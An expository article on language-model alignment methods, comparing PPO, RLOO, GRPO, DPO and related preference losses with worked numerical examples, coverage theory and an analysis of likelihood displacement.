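# How policy-gradient training, direct preference methods and reward regression compare in aligning language models

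## The reward-model pipeline and what can go wrong in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it because much of what they want from a model, such as tact or a sensible refusal, is easier to recognise than to specify. After pretraining alone, a model has learned only to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, calendar trivia and scraps of text from search pages. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained with RLHF and related methods, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

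The standard form of RLHF trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict human judgements, and then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. This second step usually uses a policy-gradient method, which samples responses and raises the probability of those that score above a baseline. The best-known such method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), has a reputation for needing a lot of compute and being hard to tune. Two families of alternatives are meant to need less compute and train more stably. Direct preference methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Reward regression methods, such as REBEL, keep the reward but replace the policy gradient with a squared-error fit. PPO, DPO and REBEL share most of their mathematics because all three optimize for high reward while limiting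 how far the model moves from a starting point.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

The first of the pipeline's three stages is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the pretrained model to reproduce those answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The resulting model is the initial policy. "Policy" is the usual name for the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the initial policy serves as the reference model.

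The reward model is trained on people's comparisons between pairs of responses to the same prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response apologises and offers a new deadline. The other advises the student to blame a busy schedule and adds that professors have to deal with it. A labeller marks the polite response as better, and the pair is added to the dataset.

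The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives every response a single number, r, and sets the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 at

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point gap raises it to 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a judge perceives each response's true score plus random noise and picks the response with the larger total. The formula follows exactly if the noise terms are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution. These assumptions are strong because they treat disagreement between people as noise around one shared score and rule out cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

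The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into one number. Training minimises the negative log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the choice people made. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

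Only score differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every response's score leaves the predictions unchanged. As Zeng and colleagues point out, preference data alone therefore do not determine a unique reward function. This ambiguity is harmless, but a more serious problem is that the labels cover only the responses people saw, and the policy will soon produce others. Lambert gives an ordinary example in which a cap on response length cuts answers off. The reward model was trained on little truncated text, so its scores for these answers are unpredictable. The usual remedy is to score only responses that end properly and to penalise the rest.

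### The objective and its optimum

Policy training then maximises

average reward − beta × KL divergence from the reference model.

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/ref(y)) over responses y that the policy produces, where π(y) and ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to y for a given prompt. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model rarely produces. Beta sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. According to Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, the penalty is crucial because the policy's text loses coherence without it.

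This objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. Written out as a sum over all responses, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − beta × Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ref(y)).

Since r(y)/beta is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/beta), both terms fit under one logarithm:

−beta × Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ref(y) exp(r(y)/beta)] ).

The expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. Dividing by its total, Z = Σ ref(y) exp(r(y)/beta), repairs that and gives

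optimal(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z.

In terms of this distribution, the objective equals beta × log Z minus beta times the KL divergence between the policy and optimal(y). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the policy equals optimal(y), so optimal(y) maximizes the objective. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, which cancels, so the reward model's arbitrary offset does not affect the optimal policy.

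Take a prompt with only three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at beta = 1 | Optimum at beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

At beta = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36, 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22 and 0.2, which add up to Z ≈ 3.78. Dividing each by Z gives the fourth column. The optimum has an average reward minus KL penalty of 1.33, compared with 1.1 for the reference model, which has no penalty, and 2 − 1.20 = 0.80 for always giving the top-scoring B. Halving beta raises the average reward from 1.53 to 1.80 and nearly triples the KL divergence, from 0.21 to 0.59.

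Nobody can compute the partition function, Z, for a real model because it sums over every possible response. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵¹ possible responses of just ten tokens. Policy-gradient methods approach the optimum by trial and error without needing Z, while DPO and REBEL eliminate it by comparing two responses to the same prompt.

### One PPO step, and what RLOO and GRPO leave out

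At the start of a PPO step, the current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the software stores the probability of every token. The reward model scores each finished response, and the reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens. PPO then subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token, equal to beta times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. Ahmadian and colleagues explain that the reward model's score is added only at the final token, so every earlier token receives just the KL penalty.

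PPO also trains a value network alongside the policy. At each token, it predicts how much reward the rest of the response will bring. The advantage is the outcome minus this prediction, so it is positive when the response went better than expected from that point. Most implementations blend the actual outcome with the value network's later predictions, in a proportion set by lambda. A low lambda gives steadier but more biased estimates, and lambda = 1 uses the actual outcome alone. Ahmadian and colleagues varied lambda on Llama-7B models with Anthropic's Helpful & Harmless data and found that training reward was highest at lambda = 1 and fell steadily as lambda dropped. Training reward is the reward model's score, not human opinion, but the result suggests that the later predictions, which account for much of PPO's complexity, help little when the policy starts from a competent language model.

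The update itself works with the probability ratio: the policy's current probability of a token divided by its probability at the time of sampling. For each token PPO maximises

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage ),

where ε is often 0.2 and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the band by the nearest edge. The formula switches off the gradient in two cases. One is a token with positive advantage whose probability has already risen by more than 20%, and the other a token with negative advantage whose probability has already fallen by more than 20%. Everywhere else PPO takes an ordinary policy-gradient step. According to Lambert, one to four such steps per batch are common. The value network meanwhile learns from its prediction errors, and the whole cycle starts again with new samples.

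REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) drops the value network. It draws several responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each. In its basic form it also does without the ratio and the clipping, and it treats the whole response as one action with one advantage. Suppose a batch contains one each of A, B and C. A's baseline is the average of 2 and 0, so its advantage is zero; B gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and C gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. (The KL term is zero at the very start, when policy and reference model are identical.)

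Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, also removes the value network but keeps the clipped ratio. It usually moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so A, B and C get advantages of 0, 1 and −1. Because of the division, rewards of 1.00, 1.01 and 0.99 would give practically the same advantages, and GRPO would update the policy as strongly for a near-tie as for a clear difference. With a noisy reward model, part of that update reflects noise. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so its advantages match RLOO's up to a constant factor.

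### Why clipping does not guarantee a small step

Clipping, which Lambert describes as a guard against drastic change in a single update, gives only weak protection. At the first gradient step on a fresh batch, the policy is still the model that produced the samples, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping does nothing. Only the step size limits how far the policy moves in that step.

The three-response prompt shows how far one step can move the policy past the clipping limit. The policy in this example is a small network with one adjustable number per response, which it exponentiates and normalises into probabilities. With the leave-one-out advantages above, averaged over the three samples, a gradient step of size 4 multiplies B's weight by e² and C's by e⁻². The probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01. B's ratio is now 2.7, although clipping is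 meant to keep it at or below 1.2. Clipping first takes effect at the second step, where it only sets the gradients for B and C to zero, so the policy stays at the new probabilities.

In a real network, a clipped probability ratio may still move, because all responses share the same parameters and updates for one token shift the probabilities of others. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that the rest of the objective can push a ratio already outside the band further out. In that analysis, clipping discourages large changes in the ratio but does not strictly limit them. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) cites a proof that clipping does not bound the KL divergence between successive policies, and shows that a useful bound would hold if ratios stayed between 0.5 and 2. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes the clipping rule as a one-sided trust region, where a trust region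 is the zone around the old policy within which an update is reliable. When the advantage is negative and the ratio is high, PPO uses the unclipped term, and the penalty grows without limit as the ratio rises.

In language models, the ratio that PPO clips can be a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tokens. One rises in probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, and PPO clips its ratio of 100 although hardly any probability has moved. The other falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio of 0.81 is just inside the clipping band, so it is not clipped, although about a fifth of the probability has moved to other tokens. The theory calls for limiting the total variation distance, which is half the average of |ratio − 1| over all tokens the old policy might have produced, but PPO checks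 the ratio only for the token that was sampled. In one of the bounds the paper proves, the possible loss grows with the square of the response length. For a thousand tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, keeping that loss below 1 would require every token's distribution to stay within about 0.0007 of the old one.

None of this shows that PPO fails in practice. Ahmadian and colleagues switched clipping off and saw no meaningful change in their reward curves. When clipping was on, it affected under 5% of the loss per batch on average, which they read as a sign that the policy moves slowly. A large change in a common token's probability can leave its ratio within the clipping range, so the low percentage is weaker evidence than the unchanged curves. Lambert adds that many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch, in which case clipping never takes effect and the KL penalty limits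 how far the policy moves. Other runs reuse each batch more. DAPO, a GRPO variant for reasoning models, takes 16 steps per batch. The Tülu 3 developers took four PPO passes per batch with their 8B and 70B models, but cut this to one at 405B to keep training stable.

### Online data, stale samples and coverage

Training is online when the policy learns from responses it generates as it trains, and offline when it learns from a fixed dataset. PPO, RLOO and GRPO are online methods, and DPO in its original form is offline. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm that can combine the two. One response in each pair comes from the current policy, and the other can come from the same policy or from an existing dataset.

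Few large runs are strictly online. Generating text is slow, so developers run it on separate processors in parallel with training, and the policy has been updated by the time a batch arrives. Samples from an earlier version of the policy are called stale, or off-policy. Taking several gradient steps on one batch also makes its samples off-policy, though to a lesser degree.

Even without delay, a mismatch can arise because the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients round numbers differently, so the same parameters give slightly different probabilities in each. Some training frameworks use the generator's probabilities as the denominator of PPO's ratio. The ratio then differs from 1 before any update, and clipping can act on the first step, partly in response to rounding error. A common fix is to recompute the old probabilities on the training side and correct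 for the mismatch with a separate weight, capped at a value such as 2.

How much a policy can learn from a dataset depends on the dataset's coverage. Coverage is the largest ratio, over all responses, of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data, and smaller values are better. If the data come from the reference model and the target is the optimum at beta = 1, the ratio is largest for response B, at 0.59/0.3 ≈ 2. At beta = 0.5 it rises to 2.7, because the policy has more freedom to move away from the data in pursuit of reward. With that target, the ratio would be 81 if B made up only 1% of the data. It would be infinite if B never occurred, and training on A and C would reveal nothing about B. Coverage is worse for long responses because the ratios for each token multiply. If the target policy is 5% more likely than the data source to produce each of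 200 tokens, it is about 17,000 times as likely to produce the whole response.

Theoretical guarantees depend heavily on data coverage. Gao and colleagues prove that REBEL can compete with any policy its data cover, provided each regression succeeds, but the guarantee does not extend to policies outside that coverage.

### Stability, cost and safety

Claims that one method is more stable than another can mean three things. The simplest is run stability, meaning that training does not collapse into degenerate text or falling reward, and that the result changes little with the random seed or the settings. PPO had a poor reputation for run stability before it was used on chatbots. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared PPO with its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization, and traced most of PPO's advantage in reward to details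 that appeared only in the code or as side remarks. An implementation that handles those details differently can therefore lose the advantage. The study concerns reinforcement learning before the chatbot era, though, and may apply less to language models, because pretraining gives them a much better starting point than random parameters.

An algorithm that trains smoothly on fresh data may still break down when its samples are many updates old, or when the generator and the trainer compute different probabilities for the same tokens. This risk matters most to developers who want to keep thousands of processors busy.

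Durable quality means that the policy's true quality holds up as optimisation continues. A run can have a perfectly smooth reward curve while true quality falls badly. Suppose B in the three-response example is a bad answer that the reward model overrates, and only A is any good. Moving from the reference model to the optimum at beta = 1 and then at beta = 0.5 raises the average reward from 1.10 to 1.53 to 1.80, while the share of good answers falls from 50% to 36% to 18%. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It happens here even though the optimiser reaches the exact optimum, and a gentler algorithm does not prevent it if it reaches the same optimum.

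Training methods also differ in the memory, running time and tuning effort they need. Memory depends largely on how many models must be loaded at once. PPO needs up to four (policy, reference model, value network and reward model) and trains two of them. RLOO and GRPO need three, but they also need several responses per prompt. Generating responses adds to running time, and offline methods avoid this step. Papers rarely include tuning effort, the number of failed or exploratory runs before a good one, in their resource figures, but it may be the largest requirement for a team without specialists.

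Safety outcomes describe how the trained model behaves: how often it helps with dangerous requests, whether it resists users' attempts to persuade it, and how often it refuses harmless questions. A high score from a reward model trained on harmlessness labels is not a safety outcome, because the policy was trained to raise that score. A stable training run isn't one either, because training can run smoothly, reproducibly and with little compute and still produce behaviour nobody wanted.

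## Theory of direct preference losses

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. The formula for the optimal policy gives the best policy for a given reward. DPO inverts this formula to find a reward for which a given policy would be best.

### Deriving the loss

The optimum of the KL-penalised objective is

optimal(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

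r(y) = beta × log(optimal(y)/ref(y)) + beta × log Z.

The incomputable Z has the same value for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Once the formula above replaces both rewards, the term beta × log Z appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The probability that people choose the preferred response becomes

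σ( beta × [ log(optimal(preferred)/ref(preferred)) − log(optimal(rejected)/ref(rejected)) ] ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Nobody has the optimal policy yet, so DPO puts the policy in training in its place. The expression in square brackets is then the margin, and the loss on one pair is

−log σ(beta × margin).

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with the reward replaced by beta × log(π(y)/ref(y)), which is usually called the implicit reward.

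The three-response example confirms the algebra. At beta = 1, the optimum gives A a probability of 0.36 and B 0.59, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 in the reference model. B's log-probability rises by 0.67 and A's falls by 0.33, so the margin of B over A is 1, which equals the difference between their rewards of 2 and 1. The calculation does not involve C, and much of the trouble with DPO comes from this omission.

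*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts alignment losses by how much information about the reward they need. Some fit the policy to its target distribution, some fit rewards or differences in reward by squared error, and DPO fits only the probability of a choice between two responses. DPO needs the least information, so labelled pairs are enough to train with it.

### The gradient and the two jobs of beta

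Each DPO step moves the parameters in the direction

beta × σ(−beta × margin) × [ gradient of log π(preferred) − gradient of log π(rejected) ].

The bracket makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The middle factor weights each pair by the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. This weight starts at 0.5 for every pair because the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero. At beta = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.27 when the margin reaches 10 and to 0.007 at 50, but rises to 0.73 if the margin falls to −10. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly.

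The weight never reaches zero, so if the dataset holds only one label for a pair, as many public datasets do, the loss keeps falling however large the margin becomes. If the pair had repeated labels and a reward gap of 1, about 27% of the labels should favour the lower-reward response, and the average loss would be lowest at a finite margin.

Beta also multiplies the whole gradient, so it sets the size of the updates as well as the strength of the tie to the reference model. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at several values of beta. The KL divergence per token peaked at 0.83 with beta = 0.002 and was 0.54 with beta = 0.01. At the smallest values the policy hardly moved because the gradients were too weak, although a smaller beta is usually taken to let the policy move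 further. Runs with nearly the same loss curve could also differ several-fold in KL divergence.

These betas are very small, and the adaptive optimisers that most developers use hide part of the effect. Still, the result is a reason not to treat DPO's beta as a direct setting for KL divergence, or to compare loss curves from runs with different betas. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss that has the same optimum but stops beta from shrinking the updates.

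### IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO

Azar and colleagues designed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to stop the margin from growing without limit. Its loss is

(margin − 1/(2 × beta))².

At beta = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5, and margins of 2 and 8 give the same loss. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, trace this target to IPO's reward, which is the probability that a response beats one drawn from the reference model and so cannot exceed 1, however one-sided the labels are.

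Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues, removes the need for pairs. It works with single responses that somebody has marked good or bad, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that a chatbot collects. With v = log(π(y)/ref(y)), the losses are

good response: λ_D × (1 − σ(beta × (v − z₀)))
bad response: λ_U × (1 − σ(beta × (z₀ − v))).

The baseline z₀ estimates the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference model, and the two λ weights let developers correct for having many more labels of one kind. Kruzhilov lists a version with −log σ in place of 1 − σ. A few mislabelled responses affect the original form less, because its gradient also shrinks when a response is far on the wrong side of the baseline.

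SimPO, by Meng, Xia and Chen, deals with length. DPO's margin adds up log-ratios over all the tokens of a response. A rise of 0.01 per token is worth 0.5 in a 50-token answer and 5 in a 500-token answer, so long preferred answers offer a cheap way to lower the loss. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token instead:

−log σ( beta × [ average log π(preferred) − average log π(rejected) ] − γ ),

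where γ is a minimum lead that the preferred response should have. The reference model has disappeared from the formula, which saves memory. It also means that nothing in the loss ties the policy to its starting point, and only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far it moves.

ORPO, by Hong, Lee and Thorne, drops the reference model too, and merges supervised fine-tuning with preference training in a single stage:

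−average log π(preferred) − λ × log σ( log odds(preferred) − log odds(rejected) ).

The odds are P/(1 − P), where P is the response's typical probability per token. The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response. DPO, IPO and SimPO have no such term.

### When DPO matches reward-model training

Every policy defines an implicit reward and every reward defines an optimal policy, so searching over policies is equivalent to searching over rewards. DPO therefore reaches the same policy as fitting a reward model and then optimising it perfectly. This equivalence is exact if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the labels are plentiful, the networks are flexible enough and the data cover every response. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, and each shortfall has different consequences.

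With one label per pair, the dataset implies that people prefer the winner 100% of the time. Hu and colleagues show that the policies that minimise the DPO loss then do not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of beta, so the KL penalty has no effect on the solution. The same labels also push a reward model towards infinite scores, but PPO then balances the finite scores it actually produces against the KL penalty, a stage that DPO lacks. Trained DPO models do stay near their reference models in practice, which Hu and colleagues attribute to constraints outside the derivation, such as early stopping and weight decay.

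The quality of the data also sets a ceiling. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the loss as

ref(y) × ( preferred(y)/rejected(y) )^(1/beta), rescaled to add up to one,

where preferred(y) and rejected(y) are the frequencies of a response among the winners and the losers. If the losers come from the reference model and beta is 1, the reference model cancels and DPO simply reproduces the distribution of the winners. This fits their experiments, in which better preferred responses improved the model consistently and changes to the rejected ones made little difference. Pan and colleagues present the formula as free of the Bradley–Terry assumption. It isn't quite, because they assume that winners and losers are drawn independently, and that alone forces the choices into Bradley–Terry form.

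A stronger claim comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. Their starting point is that the optimal policy inherits some of the reference model's bias:

log(optimal(preferred)/optimal(rejected)) = log(ref(preferred)/ref(rejected)) + reward gap/beta.

Suppose the reference model is 20 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one, and the preferred response's reward is higher by 1. At beta = 1, the optimal policy is still 7 times as likely to produce the rejected response. At beta = 0.1, it is far more likely to produce the preferred one. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the optimal policy is more likely to produce the preferred response than the rejected one for every pair.

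The "only if" is hard to accept. The substitution that produces the DPO loss is algebraic and holds whichever response the optimal policy favours. In the 20-to-1 example with beta = 1, DPO with plentiful labels reaches the same 7-to-1 policy as training through a reward model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's own optimum favours the rejected response in such cases. For long answers, raw probabilities are also a poor measure of quality, because a good answer with a hundred extra tokens can easily be millions of times less likely than a short bad one.

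DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, so monitoring the loss alone can mislead. A policy that moves from 20-to-1 to 10-to-1 against the preferred response has lowered its loss but still usually gives the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues add that such policies get stuck because the gradient fades, but whether this happens depends heavily on beta. If the log-ratio of the preferred to the rejected response starts at −10, then by the time the policy gives both equal probability, the gradient weight has dropped to 0.27 at beta = 0.1, which is still a useful signal, and to 0.00005 at beta = 1. They propose subtracting an extra margin inside σ, so that the policy has to favour the preferred response outright.

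### Minimisers that the KL-regularised objective rejects

The failures so far concern responses in the dataset, while *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examines responses outside it. The paper proves that every policy obtainable by fitting a reward model and optimising it perfectly also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies minimising the DPO loss cannot be obtained this way.

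If a policy is optimal under the KL-penalised objective for a reward model that fits the labels as well as possible, it also minimises the DPO loss, because its implicit reward equals the model's reward up to a constant and so fits the labels equally well. Xu and colleagues show with a counterexample that the converse is false. Their reference model produces responses 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each and never produces response 3, and the dataset holds one pair, in which response 1 beats response 2. The DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^beta), where a and b are the policy's probabilities for responses 1 and 2. This loss is zero whenever b is zero, so a policy that gives 0.1 to response 1 and 0.9 to response 3 minimises it. That policy cannot be optimal under the KL-penalised objective, because the penalty for producing a response that the reference model never produces is infinite.

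The same thing happens without any zeros. In the running example, suppose beta is 1 and the data contain one pair, with B preferred to A.

| Policy (A, B, C) | DPO loss | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.693 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| True optimum: 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 | 0.313 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Drifted policy: 0.001, 0.002, 0.997 | 0.262 | 0.005 | −1.58 |

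The drifted policy has the lowest loss of the three, even though it produces the worst response almost every time. The loss depends only on how a policy's B-to-A ratio compares with the reference model's, and the drifted policy's ratio is 3.3 times as high.

More labels on the same pair would not help, because they would only fix the margin at 1, and the probabilities 0.001, 0.0016 and 0.9974 also give a margin of about 1. IPO's target margin of 0.5 does not prevent this either, because the probabilities 0.0015, 0.0015 and 0.997 meet it almost exactly.

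A reward model has no information about C either. The drifted policy is the exact optimum for a reward model that scores C 6.6 points above B, and such a model would still fit the one label. Xu and colleagues' strict separation depends on the zero probability in their reference model. A real language model gives every response some probability. With such a reference model, and a reward model that could assign any score, every DPO solution would also be the optimum for some best-fitting reward model.

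DPO and PPO differ in practice because PPO samples C as soon as it becomes likely and applies the KL penalty to it. Reward models also usually give unfamiliar text moderate scores. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's KL penalty kept such responses unlikely, even though the reward model overrated some of them.

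### Coverage for offline and online training

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved this difference formally in *The Importance of Online Data*. They compare two conditions on the reference model, which in their setting also generates the data. Global coverage requires the ratio π(y)/ref(y) to be at most C for every possible policy π and every response y, so the reference model must give each response a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

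Local coverage is not enough for DPO, even when the implicit reward has only a small average error on the responses that the reference model produces. Suppose the reference model covers two responses out of three, and the implicit reward is 0.1 too low on both, at beta = 1. Each probability is then about 10% too low. Because probabilities must add up to one, the missing 10% goes to the third response, which the reference model never produces, so the KL divergence is infinite. A similar argument applies to IPO. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to C times the square root of the error.

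Reward-model training needs only local coverage if the reward scores are bounded. If they lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model cannot exceed 2R/beta, so the data need to cover only policies within that limit. This condition is realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implicit reward, by contrast, has no natural bound.

The theorem compares worst cases and gives little information about typical ones. There are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token responses, and the least likely has a probability below 10⁻⁵¹, so the global constant exceeds 10⁵¹ and DPO's guarantee is too loose to be useful. The online guarantee can be weak as well. With scores between −5 and 5 and beta = 0.1, the KL limit is 100, which allows the policy to move far from the reference policy, and Song and colleagues note that the coverage constant can grow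 exponentially with that limit. The analysis also assumes that the online method finds the exact optimum for its reward model, which PPO may not do.

### How likelihood displacement happens

A bad solution does harm only if training reaches it. In the small policy from the PPO example, which has one adjustable number per response, gradient descent on the pair "B over A" raises B's number, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Once A's and B's numbers have each changed by 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.15, 0.68 and 0.17. Training is moving the policy toward B and never produces the drifted policy.

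Pan and colleagues prove a general result that a response missing from the data keeps its probability during DPO training. But even in the small example, the probability of C falls from 0.20 to 0.17 because probabilities must add up to one. The result can fail badly in a real network, where responses share parameters.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) explain likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response loses probability during preference training even though the loss goes down. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, both can lose probability as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then moves to other responses.

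The mechanism is easiest to see with one-word answers. A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, and each word in its vocabulary has its own list, called the unembedding. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the products to get the word's score, and the scores determine the probabilities. To raise "No" relative to "Never", gradient descent moves the hidden embedding in the direction of No's unembedding minus Never's. The scores of all other words whose unembeddings point in that direction also rise.

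Suppose the unembeddings are single numbers that measure negativity: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". If the model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the difference between their unembeddings is −1, so training pushes the hidden embedding towards less negativity. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, shifting the hidden embedding by −2 changes them to 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76. The DPO loss at beta = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.13, but the model now mostly answers "Yes".

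Real models behave in much the same way. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train small models on a single prompt whose preferred and rejected answers were single tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, on average over ten runs, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and made "No" and "Never" more likely. The preferred answer also lost probability under IPO, and in models that had not had supervised fine-tuning.

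For longer responses, Razin and colleagues propose a similarity score called CHES. It sums the hidden embeddings over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly and that training on the pair tends to lower the preferred response's probability. The derivation unrealistically assumes that hidden embeddings can be adjusted freely, but the score still identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement in two standard datasets. Pairs of similar refusals are a clear danger, because training on them can make a model refuse less.

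Displacement can also be useful. Song and colleagues describe three responses with the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), in a setting where the data leave out the best response. Suppose the third response is the best, and people prefer the second to the first. If each starts with a probability of one third, a step along the difference between the features of the second and first can change the probabilities to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The preferred response becomes less likely, but the model correctly extrapolates to a better response further in the same direction. The geometry is the same as with "No" and "Never". Whether the extrapolation helps depends on which responses lie in that direction, and a loss computed only from the pair doesn't take their quality into account.

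### Likelihood terms and on-policy pairs

Defenders of direct methods have two replies, and both remove part of the problem. One is to add the fine-tuning loss −log π(preferred), a likelihood term meant to keep the preferred response from losing probability. In the example with one pair, giving this term a weight of 0.1 raises the drifted policy's loss from 0.26 to 0.88 and the true optimum's only from 0.31 to 0.37, so the true optimum now has the lower loss. However, the term also trains the model to imitate preferred responses that are only the better of two poor ones. Razin and colleagues derive theoretically why the term reduces displacement, but in their refusal experiments it worked less well than removing pairs with high CHES scores.

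Hu and colleagues go further and rebuild the loss without an implicit reward. One version of their explicit preference optimisation, EXPO, is

log(1 + π(rejected)/π(preferred)) − λ × average of log π(y) over responses y from the reference model.

The second part penalises a policy for giving low probability to responses the reference model is likely to generate, and it needs no samples from the policy. With λ = 0.1, the drifted policy scores 0.94 and the true optimum 0.60. With λ = 0.01, the drifted policy again scores lower than the true optimum, so the protection depends on the value of λ.

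Hu and colleagues' main argument for EXPO is that DPO, IPO and their relatives push the policy away from the reference model even on prompts where the reference model already answers ideally, because moving away lowers the loss for almost any set of labels. As beta shrinks, these methods also put all the probability on the best response. In a test where the true preferences corresponded to probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, DPO and IPO converged on the top response alone, while EXPO recovered the three proportions. A developer who wants varied answers in proportion to people's tastes will prefer EXPO, but others may not consider this concentration a defect. The KL-penalised objective itself concentrates on the top response when beta is small, so PPO with a perfect reward model would do the same.

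The other reply is to train on-policy, with fresh pairs sampled from the current policy. If C starts to gain probability, it appears in the pairs, a labeller marks it as worse, and the loss lowers its probability. On a single comparison of B with C, the drifted policy would have a loss of 6.6, compared with 0.13 for the true optimum. The correction has to come early, because two samples from the reference model pair C with a different response 32% of the time, while two samples from the drifted policy do so only 0.6% of the time.

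The new pairs also need labels, which often come from a reward model or another language model. This brings back part of the machinery that DPO was meant to avoid. Displacement remains possible, since the analysis by Razin and colleagues covers pairs from the model itself as well as fixed datasets. Drawing only the rejected responses from the current policy may add little, since Pan and colleagues show that a simplified form of DPO then amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the fixed preferred responses.

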